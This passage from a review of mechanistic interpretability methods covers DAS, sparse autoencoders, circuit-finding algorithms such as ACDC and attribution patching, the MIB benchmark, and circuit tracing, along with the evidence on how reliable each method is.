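Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names inside an MLP layer that contributes very little to the known circuit. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference.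 They also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They also apply the removal test to *h₃*, which Makelov and colleagues themselves consider the genuine direction. The full patch changes the output from 1 to 5, but after the removal the output reaches only 1.8, so the test would reject *h₃* as well. In GPT-2, the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues take as a failure to find anything.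 Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components share the signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

The calculation for *h₃* shows that the removal test alone can't identify an illusion. The result for the entire MLP activation is harder to explain away, because one would have to suppose that the layer carries two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, and they consider that many cancelling pairs implausible. The experiment with random weights supports them. The two sides did not disagree much in the end, since Geiger became a co-author of the conference version of the paper he had criticised.

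Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream because no earlier component at that token position can bypass it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and chooses subspaces by their statistical independence rather than by the size of the patching effect.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS normally searches for linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test can become trivial. If a network solves a task, then any algorithm for that task will match it perfectly under some sufficiently complex map. The proof covers swaps between activations that real inputs can produce, and it assumes that:

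- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation that leads to it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation that identifies the input also determines every variable the algorithm would compute from that input. A powerful enough map can calculate those variables itself and, after a swap, output an activation that leads to the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

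Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, and on the names task the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with language models whose weights were random. Linear maps came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained.

One reply is that a good explanation should work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map did well on unseen sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test names were different, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem. Geiger and colleagues also connect the choice of permissible maps to generalisation and prediction. They point out that philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when loose definitions of "implementing" a computation seemed to let almost any physical system implement almost any computation.

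Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when there is independent reason to believe the relevant features are linear, but they have no general way to decide how complex a map may be. The method therefore raises the same dispute as powerful probes, which it was supposed to avoid. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations, the kind of map DAS originally used, failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

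These objections apply to methods that train a map or a direction. Replacing a component's whole activation with one from another run trains neither, so the result cannot come from an overfitted map. Self-repair and unnatural combinations of activations can still distort it.

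## How are features and circuits found automatically, and how reliable are the results?

Distributed alignment search can find the direction for a variable only after a researcher has guessed that the model uses that variable, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no such guess. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. If the model stores many features in superposition, each dictionary direction should ideally match one feature.

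In the basic version that Bereska and Gavves present, an encoder turns the activation *h* into a longer list of values *z*, called latents. A decoder turns the latents back into an approximation *h′*:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

h′ = W_dec z = Σ zᵢfᵢ

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + α Σ zᵢ

Here *fᵢ* is the dictionary direction for latent *i*. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total size of the latents, weighted by α.

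Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activation exactly with latents of 1.2 and 1.6, and the third does so alone with a latent of 2. Both solutions have zero error and differ only in the penalty, which is 2.8α for the pair and 2α for the single direction, so training favours the single direction.

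The same penalty also makes active latents too small, an effect known as shrinkage. With only the third direction active, the loss is (2 − z)² + αz, which is lowest at z = 2 − α/2. If α is 0.4, the latent is 1.8 and the rebuilt activation is 10% too short. Gated SAEs reduce shrinkage by separating the choice of active latents from the estimate of their sizes. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the others to zero.

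### When a shorter description is the wrong one

The penalty favours short descriptions whether or not they match the way the model works. In the example, even if the model had two separate features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) that often occurred together, the SAE would lower the penalty by learning their combination.

David Chanin and colleagues studied a related failure in *A is for Absorption* (2024). An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the L latent may then stay at zero on "lion". Suppose the model represents the initial letter as (1, 0) and the animal as (0, 1), so that "lion" produces (1, 1). Using two separate latents would add 2α to the sparsity penalty. A single "lion" latent pointing halfway between the two directions adds only about 1.4α, so it absorbs the information about the letter.

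The L latent would look like a clean detector to someone who examined it, and its exceptions are hard to notice. A monitor that relied on a latent to detect deception could miss cases in a similar way. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, which is awkward because researchers widen SAEs to find more specific features.

### Does a second SAE find the same features?

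SAEs are the only observational method that Bereska and Gavves rate as comprehensive without qualification in their review's table. They also call SAEs simple and scalable, and cite mathematical guarantees that a sparse dictionary is unique and stable under certain conditions. But they warn that SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

One test of reliability is to train an SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%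 of them. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and even with nine seeds about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Many of these latents had good explanations, so any single run misses features that a person could interpret.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima. A guarantee about the best possible dictionary helps little if each run stops at a different, slightly worse one. They found more overlap between runs of older SAEs, which use the penalty above, than between runs of TopK SAEs.

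In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less instability. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Their result does not contradict the lower figures, because their model and dictionary were smaller and they compared only decoder directions.

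The unstable latents mattered less. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. They also responded more often to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in every run. The SAEs had apparently found the same region of activation space and divided it differently, much as one can describe a plane with many different pairs of axes. If so, the region an SAE finds is reproducible, but researchers should not treat each latent in it as a unit that the model uses.

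In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data, for which researchers know the true features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. It is unclear how closely such data resemble a language model's activations.

The usual quality scores might not reveal this kind of failure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on randomised ones. In many settings the two had similar reconstruction scores, and a language model could explain their latents about equally well. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it, which presumably gives the language model something to label.

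### Comparisons with ordinary probes

An SAE with imperfect features could still be useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each dataset, they picked the latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly.

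With plenty of data, adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered performance. The SAE probes gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes combine latents from every token in the prompt, that share rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

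They also found that a latent's label can be a poor description of its behaviour. A latent for mentions of living rooms identified the English phrase almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. Another latent detected Italian subjects very well, although its automatic label described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

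In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison on the task of detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

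Sam Marks, who has used SAEs in his work on circuits, objected that this is not a fair test of an SAE. The task may depend on many concepts, so even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not help a classifier that can use only a few latents. This is a good reply to the sparse-probe results, but Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse than a probe on the original activations. A perfect decomposition would have preserved that information, so the result counts directly against calling these SAEs comprehensive.

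Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple baselines also outperformed SAEs at steering. Smith and colleagues' team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs for exploration. For example, SAEs had helped the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its dataset were formatted differently. Nanda (2025), in the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described the team's wider move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards work it can test on concrete tasks.

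### Counting features without naming them

Bereska has since used SAEs for a purpose that demands less of individual latents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure how much superposition a layer contains. They calculate each latent's share *pᵢ* of the total activation over many inputs, and from these shares an effective number of features:

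F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), ψ = F/N,

where *N* is the number of neurons. If four latents have equal shares, F is 4, and in a layer of two neurons ψ is 2. If one latent has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F falls to about 2.6 and ψ to 1.3. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons. The values they obtained through SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with those they got by applying the same measure to the models' own weights, which mainly shows that the SAE step preserves the measurement. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the absolute numbers are right, and when the penalty was too weak, the count kept growing with the size of the dictionary. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed with the same settings.

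This may avoid part of the seed problem, because *F* depends on how activation is distributed among latents, not on what each latent represents. However, they warn that another initialisation could change the count. In one of their exploratory results, dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half, perhaps because redundant copies of some features left less room for others. The review had mentioned dropout as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons.

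### Finding a circuit edge by edge

A list of features does not include the connections between them. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry one node's output to a later node. Working backwards from the output, the algorithm replaces the value on one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted input and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge from the circuit and leaves its value corrupted. Otherwise, it restores the original value.

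Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already worked out by hand. The circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to the known circuit, and it recovered all five types of component. But if two components can replace each other, like the inputs of an OR gate, the algorithm can delete whichever it tests first and keep the other, so the resulting circuit doesn't show that the model had a backup.

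Testing tens of thousands of edges one at a time is also slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from derivatives:

effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a,

where *a* is an activation and *m* a measure of the output, such as the difference between two answers' scores. The derivative comes from the clean run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that also supplies derivatives during training, are enough for the whole model.

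The estimate is poor where the model is strongly nonlinear. Suppose m = ReLU(a), and *a* is −1 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted one. The true effect of the patch is 3, but the derivative at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. A variant uses integrated gradients, averaging the derivative over several points between the two runs. With five evenly spaced points, −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3, the average derivative is 0.8. Multiplying it by the change in *a*, which is 4, gives an estimate of 3.2.

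### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared such methods on the same tasks. They kept a proposed circuit, replaced everything outside it with activations from another input, and calculated its faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The score is the average distance from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better.

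Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. On the task with Mary and John, where lower scores are better, its main version scored 0.03 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5, while randomly chosen circuits scored above 0.7. Exact patching of each edge, which attribution patching approximates, scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues say they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples. They also note that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of changing many together, but attribution patching has the same limitation, so this can't explain why it did better.

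A faithful circuit may still contain the wrong edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit and checked how well each method distinguished the circuit's edges from the model's other edges. The best version of attribution patching reached an AUROC of 0.81, but the version with the best overall faithfulness reached only 0.71. Information flow routes also reached 0.71, although this method never intervenes on the model and mostly produced much less faithful circuits. The test covered only one small model.

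The benchmark also tested whether SAE latents are better units for intervention than neurons, using interchange intervention accuracy. For each variable, such as the continent of a city, a trained mask selected which neurons, latents or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to swap. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers.

| What the researcher swaps | Continent of a city | Position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question |
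|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 63 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 51 |
| Selected principal components | 63 | 52 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 44 |

DAS had an obvious advantage because it could fit its directions to the variable. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against SAEs. These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, yet the SAE latents did no better.

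Other teams later entered their own methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, and so did filtering out components with unstable effects. Non-linear methods substantially improved the search for variables, but that gain needs careful checking because of Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted maps.

### Letting observation propose and intervention test

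Bereska and Gavves recommend combining the two kinds of method. An SAE can supply candidate features, and patching can then test whether the model uses them. This works even if the candidates aren't the model's one true set of features, because a candidate the model doesn't use should fail the test.

Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024. The nodes are sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of whole attention heads or layers, and attribution patching estimates each latent's effect on the output. The circuit also includes nodes for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so this error remains visible.

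Marks and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the latents in its circuit and switched off those that seemed to concern gender, which made the classifier rely more on profession. Marks considers the method's main attraction to be that it required no examples that separated gender from profession. But other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and is less confident that the method would work on a more complicated one.

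In Anthropic's circuit tracing, from 2025, researchers replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weakest connections from the resulting graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Texas features between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, it answered Sacramento.

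The replacement model only approximates the original. In Anthropic's tests, its most likely next token matched the original's about half of the time. To trace a prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two models agree, but these terms have no interpretation. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, a graph may describe a mechanism that exists only in the replacement model, so the swap from Texas to California in the original model is better evidence than the graph.
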